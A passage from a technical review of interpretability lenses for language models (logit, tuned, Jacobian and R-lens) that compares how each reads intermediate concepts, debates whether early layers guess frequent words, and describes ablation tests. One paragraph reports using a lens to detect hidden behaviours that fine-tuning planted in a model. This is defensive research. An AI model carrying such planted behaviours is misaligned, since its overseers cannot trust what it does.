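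The formula averages over later positions, whereas Anthropic's code adds them up. If every pair of positions counts equally, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which RMSNorm removes. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the code also skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, which may matter more. Those positions tend to attract a lot of attention and have unusual states. In the GPT-2 test *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the typical rank of the model's eventual top token in the lens's early-layer readings was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. But Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from leaving out the first few tokens, so it is worth trying more than one setting on a new model.

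They tested several other choices too:

- The target can be the state just before the last layer instead of the final state. This was their default for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes put more noise into the readings.
- The attention weights can stay fixed during backpropagation. The Jacobian then includes what attention moves between positions, but not changes in where it looks.
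- The average can cover only the effect on the current position, or only the effects on later ones.

None of these changed the results much. A study should still specify its choices, because two matrices with the same name may have different targets.

Two tests can catch mistakes in the code. First, replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix must reproduce the logit lens exactly. Second, slightly changing a state and running the remaining layers should change the final state by the amount that the Jacobian for that text predicts. The code in the GPT-2 post passed both tests, with a relative error below one in a million on the second. That test required 64-bit arithmetic because 32-bit rounding errors hid the small differences.

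### The three lenses on the same prompts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues needed prompts for which they knew what the model had to work out along the way. They assembled six sets, each with an intermediate concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the expected output:

- *Multihop* prompts require two facts in sequence, such as identifying a planet and then giving its color.
- *Multilingual* prompts ask a question in another language, and the intermediate concept is an English word.
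- *Order of operations* prompts contain arithmetic with an intermediate result.
- *Association* prompts describe something without naming it.
- *Poetry* prompts stop before a line that has to rhyme.
- *Typo* prompts contain a misspelled word, and the intermediate concept is the correct spelling.

For each prompt, the researchers chose one position and checked whether the concept appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. They repeated this for a range of values of k and combined the results into a score. A score of 1 means that the concept ranked first in at least one layer for every prompt.

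The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association prompts and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a period or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would be expected to show mostly that token.

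On one multihop prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but returned only meaningless fragments at earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about two fifths of the way through the layers. At some layers its list also included "Mars", but ranked below likely outputs.

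The training objective can explain this. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, which doesn't include the word "Mars", so a reading that ranks "Mars" first counts as an error. If a state that represents Mars usually leads to the answer "red" in such contexts, training can fit a map from that state to "red", even if the model hasn't yet retrieved the color at that layer. The Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the final output. Across ordinary text, a state that represents Mars presumably makes the word "Mars" more likely, either immediately or later.

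The ranking reverses if the goal is to predict the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the final output and how often the top tokens matched. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three, with higher divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

This changes how to read the GPT-2 result, in which the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at almost every layer. That test ranked the model's own next token, the task on which the Jacobian lens also did worst on Claude. The post included a second test, on tokens one to five positions ahead, and the Jacobian lens lost there as well. The second result is more of a problem for the Jacobian lens, because the method averages over later positions. But the post, whose author describes themself as a beginner, did not test the recovery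 of unspoken concepts.

The six prompt sets have limits too. The Jacobian lens's own developers designed them. A concept counted as recovered if it appeared at any layer, so a lens could get a perfect score without returning anything sensible in the first third of the layers. The scores support using the Jacobian lens to look for intermediate concepts, but they don't show how early it can find them.

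| Lens | What it does to the state first | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | What would the model output if it stopped here? |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓx_ℓ + b_ℓ | How much of the final output can a fitted map recover from this state? |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓx_ℓ | Which tokens does a state like this tend to make more likely, now or later, across many texts? |

Barez and colleagues say the Jacobian lens aims to show what the model is computing internally, not just what it will predict. That is a fair description of the aim, but the lens relies on an average over other texts, which can't establish what the model is computing on the text at hand. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran ablation and swap tests.

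### Why an average of slopes might work

A derivative describes only the effect of a small change. The Jacobian lens averages derivatives from many texts and multiplies that average by a whole state, which is not a small change, so it isn't obvious that the output should be meaningful.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a justification. They treat the rest of the model as a function f that turns an early state x into the average of the final states at this position and later ones. They then consider the best prediction of f(x) of the form Wx + b, with "best" meaning the smallest average squared error. The solution is ordinary linear regression:

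W* = Cov(f(x), x) Cov(x)⁻¹

b* = E[f(x)] − W*E[x]

One could compute W* from pairs of early and final states without taking a derivative. But if the early states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly equal to W*. This is a case of Stein's lemma. Integration by parts turns the average derivative into

E[J_f(x)] = −E[f(x)s(x)ᵀ]

where s(x) is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of x. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, s(x) is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ). Substituting this gives the regression formula for W*.

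For example, let f(x) = x³, whose slope at x is 3x². If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope is 3, and the regression line, which is the best linear fit, also has slope 3. If x is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the regression line has slope 0.6.

Yan and colleagues distinguish two errors. The first arises because even the best linear map can't fully reproduce a nonlinear function. The second arises because the average Jacobian isn't the best linear map when the states aren't Gaussian. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest at the earliest layers, where many nonlinear steps remain, and shrank closer to the output. This may be one reason early Jacobian-lens readings are often noisy.

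The regression formula also contains a constant, b*, which the Jacobian lens leaves out. This is the same omission as in the toy model.

The argument may apply only loosely to real models. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their numbers can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A second problem, which Gurnee and colleagues mention in connection with a related method, is that the output depends on more than one state. In the Colosseum prompt, the final output depends on the state at the last "of" and on the states at "Colosseum", and these probably vary together across texts. A regression on the state at "of" would therefore attribute some of the other states' influence to that state. A derivative would not, because it holds the other states fixed.

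The measured differences between the lenses support the same conclusion. The tuned lens is close to a regression on the final output, though it minimizes a different error and uses only the current position. If averaging derivatives and fitting a regression gave nearly the same matrix, the two lenses should have similar directions for each token. But in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, these directions were nearly at right angles. The Gaussian result probably explains why the method can work near the output better than it describes what the method does in early layers.

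### Which directions survive the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues take another approach that does not require Gaussian states. They ask which directions in an early state still have a large effect after the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they define three quantities:

- The *magnitude* a(v) is the average size of the change in the final state when one pushes the early state along v.
- The *lag coherence* ρ_τ(v) is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the changes at different later positions agree.
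- The *context coherence* ρ_c(v) is also between 0 and 1 and measures how well the changes in different texts agree.

The length of J_ℓv is the product of the three:

‖J_ℓv‖ = ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v)

The definitions imply that a direction can have a strong effect in every text and still nearly disappear from the lens if that effect varies between texts.

Suppose the last layer of the toy model swaps the two coordinates in half of all texts and leaves them alone in the other half. Every entry of the average Jacobian is then 0.5. Multiplying (3, 1) by this matrix gives (2, 2), and all three tokens get the same score. The difference between the two coordinates decides the output in each text, but it favors "the" in one half and "Paris" in the other, so averaging cancels it.

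Ostrow and colleagues measured the three quantities in four open models, on text they had not used to compute the lens. The directions the lens weighted most heavily generally had the highest values of all three, and the values fell steadily as the weight decreased. Directions from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which the states vary most, showed no such order.

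They also trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences with three hidden variables. The theory predicted how the lens should rank these variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the predicted ranking was right in every run. When they differed in how fast they changed from token to token, it was right in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The results for context coherence were noisier.

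According to this theory, the lens favors information that stays relevant over many tokens, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes with every word, such as the part of speech. Early layers may well hold a lot of fast-changing information, which the lens could miss even if it strongly affects the next word. To pick out this information, Ostrow and colleagues propose modified lenses that weight later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency. So far they have shown this only on the artificial task.

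Yan and colleagues found that a small share of the pairs of positions accounts for most of the average. Many of these pairs connect a position with itself or a near neighbor, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. The researchers then computed the lens from only the 20 percent of pairs with the largest Jacobians. On the six kinds of prompts from Anthropic's comparison, the intermediate concept now made the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. Keeping only 1 percent of the pairs lowered that number to 16.5. The multihop prompts did not improve, so the gain depends on the task.

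### The R-lens

If errors build up over the layers between a state and the output, one remedy is to change how derivatives are propagated backward. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) does this with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its input. It changes three steps of the backward pass and keeps the same forward pass, averaging and formula for the reading.

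The first is normalization. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of a state, so the ordinary derivative along the state's own direction is zero. The R-lens treats the number that RMSNorm divides by as a constant, so that what the state already contains can still count toward the result.

The second concerns the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. Many current models use SiLU, which multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. For z = −2, the factor is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The ordinary derivative there is −0.09, because the factor also changes with z. The R-lens instead uses the factor, 0.12, which gives the actual output when multiplied by z.

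In these models, the feed-forward layer also multiplies two branches. If both branches grow by 1 percent, their product grows by about 2 percent, so ordinary derivatives count the product twice. The third rule halves the derivative through each branch.

The result is no longer an average derivative. It comes closer to splitting up the model's actual output than to predicting the effect of a small change, so the definition of the Jacobian lens doesn't fully apply. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the new matrix still maps to the same output space and vocabulary. However, the directions that stand out can change, particularly in early layers.

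Blank and colleagues compared the two lenses on five kinds of prompts similar to Anthropic's. Unlike Anthropic's score, theirs averaged over layers, so a lens scored higher if it found a concept earlier. They tested ordinary models as well as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest model of either type. On all the others it recovered more concepts, both in the first half of the layers and overall. This advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't show it until layer 14. The word "sushi" alone might be enough to bring up "Japan", so this doesn't mean the model had begun to answer the question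 by layer 2.

Braun and colleagues tested the R-lens on a different task and found no such benefit. They use a lens to turn words of doubt and certainty into directions at a chosen layer, then use those directions to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. At every layer of Qwen3.5-27B, they compared the R-lens with a Jacobian lens computed from the same text. The scores were very similar, and the R-lens did no better in the early layers. The comparison used one model and one random seed, and the scores came from the state at the end of the model's written reasoning. At that position, early layers may have little information about the reliability of the answer, in which case a better lens wouldn't help. Still, the result suggests that the improvement on word recovery won't carry over to every use of early layers.

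A later method, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines similar backward rules with a different average. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how it sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster and takes a weighted sum of these Jacobians. The weights come from labeled tasks with known intermediate concepts, and clusters that give incoherent readings get little or negative weight. This makes the J++-lens partly a trained method again, so good scores on similar recovery tasks are less surprising.

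Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to look for hidden behaviors that fine-tuning had planted in a model. They converted the main changes in the model's weights into tokens. In all 12 of their settings, which used variants of one 4-billion-parameter model, the J++-lens ranked words that named the hidden behavior higher than the logit lens did. The plain Jacobian lens improved the typical rank within a layer in 10 of the 12, but it rarely improved the combined rank over all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

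## Do early layers guess frequent words?

A tuned lens decodes even a model's lowest layers into real words, most of them very common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern to the model itself. In its "guess-then-refine" account, early layers predict frequent words such as "the" and "of", and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. But a tuned lens adds a fitted constant to every state, and that constant can favor common words regardless of what the state contains. The claim therefore depends on how much of each reading comes from the model rather than the lens.

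### The evidence from four models

Gupta and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues published. Their inputs were passages from English Wikipedia, each cut off at a random word boundary. They counted how often every token occurs in Wikipedia and used the counts to sort each model's vocabulary into four groups.

| Tokens by frequency | Share of all tokens in Wikipedia |
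|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

In Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75 percent of the first-layer readings. Those ten tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. The rarest group of tokens made up about 10 percent of the top-ranked tokens in early layers and around four times that share in the final predictions. The other three models showed a similar trend.

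The researchers then counted how often the top token at an early layer differed from the final prediction. In Pythia, first-layer top tokens from the most frequent group differed almost 80 percent of the time, and those from the rarest group differed nearly every time.

The proposed explanation is that an early layer has little information to use. Few attention layers have gathered context by then, and earlier research places much of a model's factual knowledge in the middle feed-forward layers. Someone guessing the next word without seeing the text would do best to pick a very common one, and training should push a model toward the same strategy.

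The plain logit lens gives the opposite result. Tokens from the rarest group dominate its early readings, and the ten most frequent tokens are a small minority. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure on early states, and they note that the rarest group contains tens of thousands of tokens. A random choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 would fall in that group 98 percent of the time, so these readings don't show that the model guesses rare words. Still, frequent words dominate the early readings only when the fitted map is used.

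*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applies the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia 160M and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and tracks how it scores the words that people chose to complete a sentence. From the first layer on, the more likely completions typically score higher than the unlikely ones. But the more likely completions may also be more common words, so ranking words by frequency alone could produce some of this difference.

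### Function words, facts and fixed answers

Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to estimate how many layers a model needs for different predictions. For each word that a model eventually predicted, they found the earliest layer at which that word ranked first. Determiners such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the model's final prediction when that final prediction was a function word or a punctuation mark.

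Facts also appeared late. A one-token answer first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3, and the first token of a longer answer at about layer 25 in both. Later tokens needed fewer layers. In Pythia, the three tokens of a three-token answer became the top prediction at layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. These figures cover only correct answers. When a model recalled a wrong fact, later tokens still needed fewer layers than the first, but the first token of a longer answer did not need more layers than a one-token answer.

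The prompts for questions with a fixed set of answers contained four worked examples and then a new item. One set of questions came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with the options A to D, and another from SST, a collection of movie reviews to label "positive" or "negative". In roughly the first half of the layers, all the valid options rose to the top of the tuned-lens readings. In the second half, their order changed until one became the model's answer.

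The researchers tested this two-step pattern without a lens, using *activation patching*, which means copying a state from one run of the model into another. They copied the state at the last position of an SST prompt into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. In three of the models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. The two layers did not match in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top of the lens's SST readings.

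This is good evidence that the last position's state comes to determine the set of possible answers partway up the stack, but it has little bearing on whether early layers guess frequent words. The patch changed only one position, so later attention heads could still draw on the rest of the MMLU prompt, and the model could recover from an early replacement regardless of what the original state had contained. The paper presents a comparison of match rates at layer 10 as a further check, but that comparison uses the tuned lens, so it can't correct for a fault in the lens.

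### Three lenses that disagree

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, layer by layer. In the first third of the layers, any two of the lenses almost never gave the same top token for the same state, and their probabilities differed widely.

Almost all of the disagreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens came from the tuned lens's constant, b_ℓ. The directions in the state that the two lenses used to score a given token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens "is ignoring the input" in these layers.

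That wording is a little too strong, because the formula still uses the state. Only the improvement over the logit lens is independent of the input. The standard recipe initializes the matrix A_ℓ to the identity, so A_ℓ may have stayed so close to it because no change of coordinates would help, or because training stopped too soon to find a useful one.

The Jacobian lens did no better at finding words in these layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured the *excess kurtosis* of its scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest and zero when the scores follow a bell curve. It was near zero through the first third of the layers, as expected if the scores were noise. The lens's top token almost never matched the model's next token, and it stayed the same from one position to the next only slightly more often than chance.

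Early layers may compute things that have no natural expression as words, or they may hold words in a form that the lens misses because it averages effects on the distant final layer. These measurements don't show which is true, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know. The R-lens recovered more concepts than the Jacobian lens in the first half of most models tested, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

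In one of their experiments, which didn't use a lens, they replaced a country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In early layers, the state moved smoothly between the two pure cases as the proportions changed. From 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something in the model therefore changes at about the depth where the Jacobian lens begins to return sensible words. This makes it less likely that the boundary is purely a product of the lens, though it doesn't show what the layers below contain.

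### How a constant can look like a guess

In the toy model with three tokens, take a tuned lens whose matrix A is the identity and whose constant b is (−2, +2).

| State | Top token, logit lens | State plus b | Top token, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | "the", 49% | (1, 3) | "Paris", 49% |
| (2, 2) | three-way tie, 33% | (0, 4) | "Paris", 58% |
| (6, 1) | "the", 53% | (4, 3) | "the", 38% |

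The state (3, 1) favors "the" and the state (2, 2) favors neither word, but the tuned lens predicts "Paris" for both, with a higher probability for (2, 2). Only a state that favors "the" very strongly, such as (6, 1), can outweigh the constant.

If the remaining layer adds (−2, +2) to every state, all three tuned-lens readings correctly predict the output, but they don't show that the early state favors "Paris". The constant approximates what later layers add on average, so when it pushes a word to the top, the support for that word may come from those layers. The same could be true of "the" in a real model. Early readings full of common words would then reflect the later layers' average contribution, which the lens includes when it reads an early state.

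A constant in a model's output layer can store word frequencies. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) set this constant to the logarithm of each token's frequency before training. In a German-to-English translation model, the constant appeared to keep storing the frequencies, leaving the rest of the network to specialize in other aspects of language.

Suppose a lens returns "the" at every early layer for every text. When the model's final prediction is "the", this lens ranks it first from the first layer. When the final prediction is "oxygen", the lens misses it until some higher layer, where the readings start to reflect real information. Plotted by part of speech, the results would suggest that the model computes function words early and nouns late, even though the early readings contain no information about the text. The pattern that Gupta and colleagues found for parts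 of speech would therefore appear under either explanation.

A lens that used only the current token could do something similar for facts. After "York", it might return "City" at the first layer because the two often occur together. The later tokens of an answer would then need fewer layers than the first token, even if the early layers had done nothing to recall the fact.

### Do the controls answer the objection?

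Gupta and colleagues anticipated that the lens might be responsible for the frequent words and offer three arguments against it.

They first averaged the probability each token received over many passages. The early tuned-lens readings of Pythia 6.9B gave each token about the same average probability as the model's final output did, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little. They conclude from this that the tuned lens doesn't inflate the probabilities of frequent words. But a lens that always returned the average of the model's outputs, whatever the text, would also pass this test. Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased when these averages are equal, so their measure can't detect such a lens either.

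A lens can also be right on average and still give misleading top tokens. Suppose the model gives "the" an average probability of 5 percent, and every other token less. The text-blind lens gives "the" 5 percent every time, which matches the average, but this makes "the" 100 percent of its top tokens. This may explain some of the gap between 75 percent at the first layer and a third at the last.

They also argue that a bias in training should make frequent words dominate at every layer, since every layer is trained with the same loss, whereas these words dominate only in early layers. However, a map trained to match the model's output will predict from word frequencies wherever it can't extract anything better from the state. This will happen mostly in early layers, whether the information is missing there or is in a form the map can't use.

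The researchers suspected that "the" might dominate the fitting because it accounts for 4 to 5 percent of the tokens in the corpus. As a third control, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, which made it count about as much as a token from the group ranked 101 to 1,000. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers.

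This makes it unlikely that "the" ranks high only because training updated the lens for it so often. It doesn't show that the word comes from the state, since a retrained constant could also favor it. The constant has 4,096 numbers, so it can't set the scores of 50,000 tokens independently. If the columns for "the", "a" and "of" in the unembedding matrix are similar, raising the scores of "a" and "of" also raises the score of "the", as happens to "river" in the toy model. No one knows whether this happened, because the test left all the other frequent words at full weight.

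None of the three arguments compares the readings with what the lens would return if the state were uninformative. The flip rate comes closer to that comparison. If first-layer readings had no connection with the text, they could match the final prediction no more often than the model makes its single most common prediction. In Pythia, slightly more than 20 percent of first-layer readings from the most frequent group matched. Without any connection to the text, that would require one token to make up a fifth of the model's predictions, but the top ten together make up only a third. So the readings probably depend on the text to some extent, though perhaps only on its last token.

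### Tests that would separate the accounts

The simplest check is to apply the lens to an uninformative state, such as the average state over many texts. This gives one fixed list of tokens for each layer. If "the" tops that list and also tops most of the actual readings, the constant explains those readings. The result for b_ℓ alone is also useful, although the final normalization will rescale it. A related check is to train a lens with only a constant and measure how much adding the matrix improves it.

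A stronger test shuffles the states, so that the lens reads a state from a different passage and its reading is scored against the original passage's output. If the score stays the same, the readings don't depend on the text. A second version swaps states only between positions with the same current token. If the score drops in the first shuffle but not in the second, the readings depend only on the current token.

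We can make the same distinction with two tables of counts. A *unigram* baseline always gives the model's overall output frequencies, and a *bigram* baseline gives the frequencies of the model's outputs after the current token.

| Test | Readings come from a constant | Readings use only the current token | Readings use earlier context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average state instead of the real one | Same top tokens | Different top tokens | Different top tokens |
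| State from any other text | Same score | Lower score | Lower score |
| State from another text, same current token | Same score | Same score | Lower score |
| Comparison with unigram baseline | No better | Better | Better |
| Comparison with bigram baseline | Worse | No better | Can be better |

The last row is less decisive than the others, because a lens could use context and still score below a good bigram table. The tuned lenses for all four of Gupta and colleagues' models are public, so these tests would need little new work. The result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not carry over to smaller models, and the tests would also show whether it does.

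*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often a tuned lens's top token was the actual next token in a 12-layer model. Applied to the embedding, before any layer, the lens was right 3.5 percent of the time, which is no more than one might expect from always answering "the". After the first layer it was right 9 percent of the time, so by then its predictions probably depend on the text. Accuracy rose only to 11.7 percent over the next three layers and reached 39 percent at the end. The paper gives "Lincoln" after "Abraham" as an example of an easy prediction that already ranks first after the first layer, and a bigram table would also get it right.

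*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect bigram predictions in early layers. It searched for small sets of parameters that reproduce a model's bigram predictions, and found more of those parameters in the first feed-forward layer than in any other part of the model. In GPT-2 Large and Pythia 160M, the first layer also rotated the states noticeably toward representations of the next token. If this holds generally, some early readings are real predictions by the model, but based on only one word.

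*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger case for early predictions. It uses affine maps trained for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the maps often ranked the model's final prediction among their top few candidates at early layers, while the logit lens almost never did until near the last layer. The paper concludes that predictive information is present from the earliest layers in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't match. That may be right, but a unigram baseline is even more important for lists of several candidates than for single tokens, because a fixed list of the ten most frequent tokens would contain Pythia 6.9B's final prediction about a third of the time.

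An even cruder baseline, which gives every token the same probability, can reveal a badly fitted lens. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this baseline's KL divergence from any output is at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits. Lopardo and colleagues found that a tuned lens for GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has a vocabulary of that size, had a divergence of about 17 bits at the input layer, compared with about 7 bits for Pythia 2.8B. They infer that the early states of models with tied embeddings are harder to align with the output. But a lens that does worse than equal probabilities has not been fitted well, so its readings at that layer are weak evidence about the model.

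To remove a lens's general preference for one of two words, one can compare their scores across inputs. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses this kind of control with vision adapters, which turn image patches into vectors that a language model can take as input. A lens can then show which words the model associates with a patch. In a model with 743 billion parameters, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on patches that showed a cat, in images without a dog, until about layer 45. When this preference was controlled for, the Jacobian lens could distinguish dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The same test on three smaller Qwen models found no comparable early signal. Early layers can therefore hold content that a lens can read, but a result from one model may not hold in another.

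### What early layers do by other measures

Researchers can study a layer without a lens by removing it or moving it. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) did both with GPT-2 and Pythia models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. When they deleted a middle layer or swapped two adjacent ones, the models kept most of their original predictions. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model.

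Based on this and other measurements, the study proposes four stages. The first is *detokenization*, in which the model combines the tokens of a split word or a name into one representation. The model then builds features of the text, turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally removes what is no longer relevant. Attention heads in early layers do attend mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier parts of a split word to its last part.

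On this account, early layers mainly work out what the input is, and progress toward the next token begins around the middle. This is compatible with guess-then-refine if the early guesses are a by-product that a fitted map can extract from a state that serves another purpose. Lad and colleagues point out that the entropy of logit lens predictions stays high until the middle layers, and that neurons which promote particular tokens appear at about the same depth. This part of the evidence for a late start relies on the unembedding matrix, so it could miss predictions in a different format.

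More recent work on detokenization weakens Gupta and colleagues' explanation for their result. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching on Llama 2 7B, one of the same four models, and located detokenization of English words in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier parts of the word to its last token, and the feed-forward layer combines it with that token's own embedding. A probe on early-layer states could detect quite reliably whether detokenization had succeeded. The state can therefore already contain specific information from earlier tokens at a depth where the tuned lens mostly returns common words, so a reading of common words doesn't show that the layer lacks such information.

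Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, studied a task that does require context. The model reads a short story about family relations and then completes a sentence about two of the characters. For example, if Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories require the model to combine up to ten relations. The researchers chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each state already was to a readable answer, rather than what it would become after further processing.

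In models from 120 million to 14 billion parameters, family words became readable only about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Some of the larger models reached plausible answers several layers sooner for short stories than for long ones. This gives limited support to the idea that easier predictions need fewer layers.

Activation patching showed that the model began relevant work before the answer was readable. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, then restored the original state at a single position and layer to see whether the original answer came back. This let them find the depth at which information about the relation had moved to other positions. In longer stories, it moved at earlier layers. A lens at the last position would miss this because the information has not yet arrived there.

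When the researchers fine-tuned every parameter of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, family words became readable at much earlier layers, especially in the larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention layers, the words appeared at about the same depth as before. Both groups of models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, so a model can learn the task without its early layers becoming easier to read.

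## Testing whether the model uses what a lens shows

A token can rank high in a reading without affecting the output, and the model can use information that no lens ranks highly. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can remove a token's direction from the state, swap the directions of two tokens, or replace the whole state with one from another prompt.

### Readable but unused, used but unread

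An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a word can appear in a lens's readings without affecting the model's output. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with one of four kinds of task, and "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readings about equally often for all four. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's states, using the method described below. After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

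The same paper has an example of information that the model uses but the lens doesn't show. The model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length and broke the new lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked the number of characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the readings, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".

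Other studies have found both kinds of mismatch. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which make a model perform a certain task when added to its states. In 15 of 72 combinations of task and model, neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens could read the right answer, but in 13 of those 15 the vector still steered the output. The criterion was lenient, since a lens only had to rank the answer in its top ten more than 10 percent of the time at any one layer. The tuned lens could read the answer in only one combination where the logit lens could not, so the logit lens's lack of a fitted map is unlikely to explain the gap.

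*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found the opposite mismatch in tiny models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested from early states, but ablating the directions those probes used had almost no effect. Blocking the attention connection that identifies the bracket to close next ruined the models' performance.

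### Ablating a token's direction

Each lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream. For the logit lens, this is the token's column u in the unembedding matrix, with the learned weights of the final normalization merged in. For the Jacobian lens it is J_ℓᵀu, and for the tuned lens A_ℓᵀu. If v is the direction scaled to length one, ablation removes the state's component along it:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

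The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a prompt that the model answers correctly and that requires a known concept the model never outputs.
2. Find the layers and positions at which the lens ranks that concept high.
3. Run the model again, remove the concept's direction at those places, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the original output and the new one, or the drop in the correct answer's probability.
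5. Repeat with control directions, removing an equally large component each time.

The controls are necessary because token directions overlap. In the toy model, no component specifically promoted "river", but ablating the "river" direction from the state (3, 1) gives (1, −1) and raises the probability of "the" from 49 to 67 percent. A change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the model was using the ablated token. Ablating a random direction shows how much any change of that size would affect the output, and ablating the direction of an unrelated word shows whether the effect is specific to the concept.

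*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested ablations with controls in Minerva-7B, using 25 prompts on which the model gave a false answer despite signs that it held the true one. Ablating the direction of the false answer corrected 11 of the 25 answers. Ablating the direction of the true answer, an unrelated token or a random direction corrected none, even though ablating the true answer disturbed the output just as much. This is good evidence that the corrections depend on removing the false answer specifically, but 18 of the 25 prompts framed the question in a similar way, and the ablation made the text worse in three cases.

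The outcome can also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre for France. The model then had to name either that country or any other country. Removing the "France" direction from 75 to 92 percent of the way through the layers made the word less likely in both tasks. Removing it from 38 to 54 percent hardly affected the naming task, but in the other task the model gave the forbidden answer about five times as often. Removing another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Someone who tested only the naming task would have concluded that the model did not use the earlier representation.

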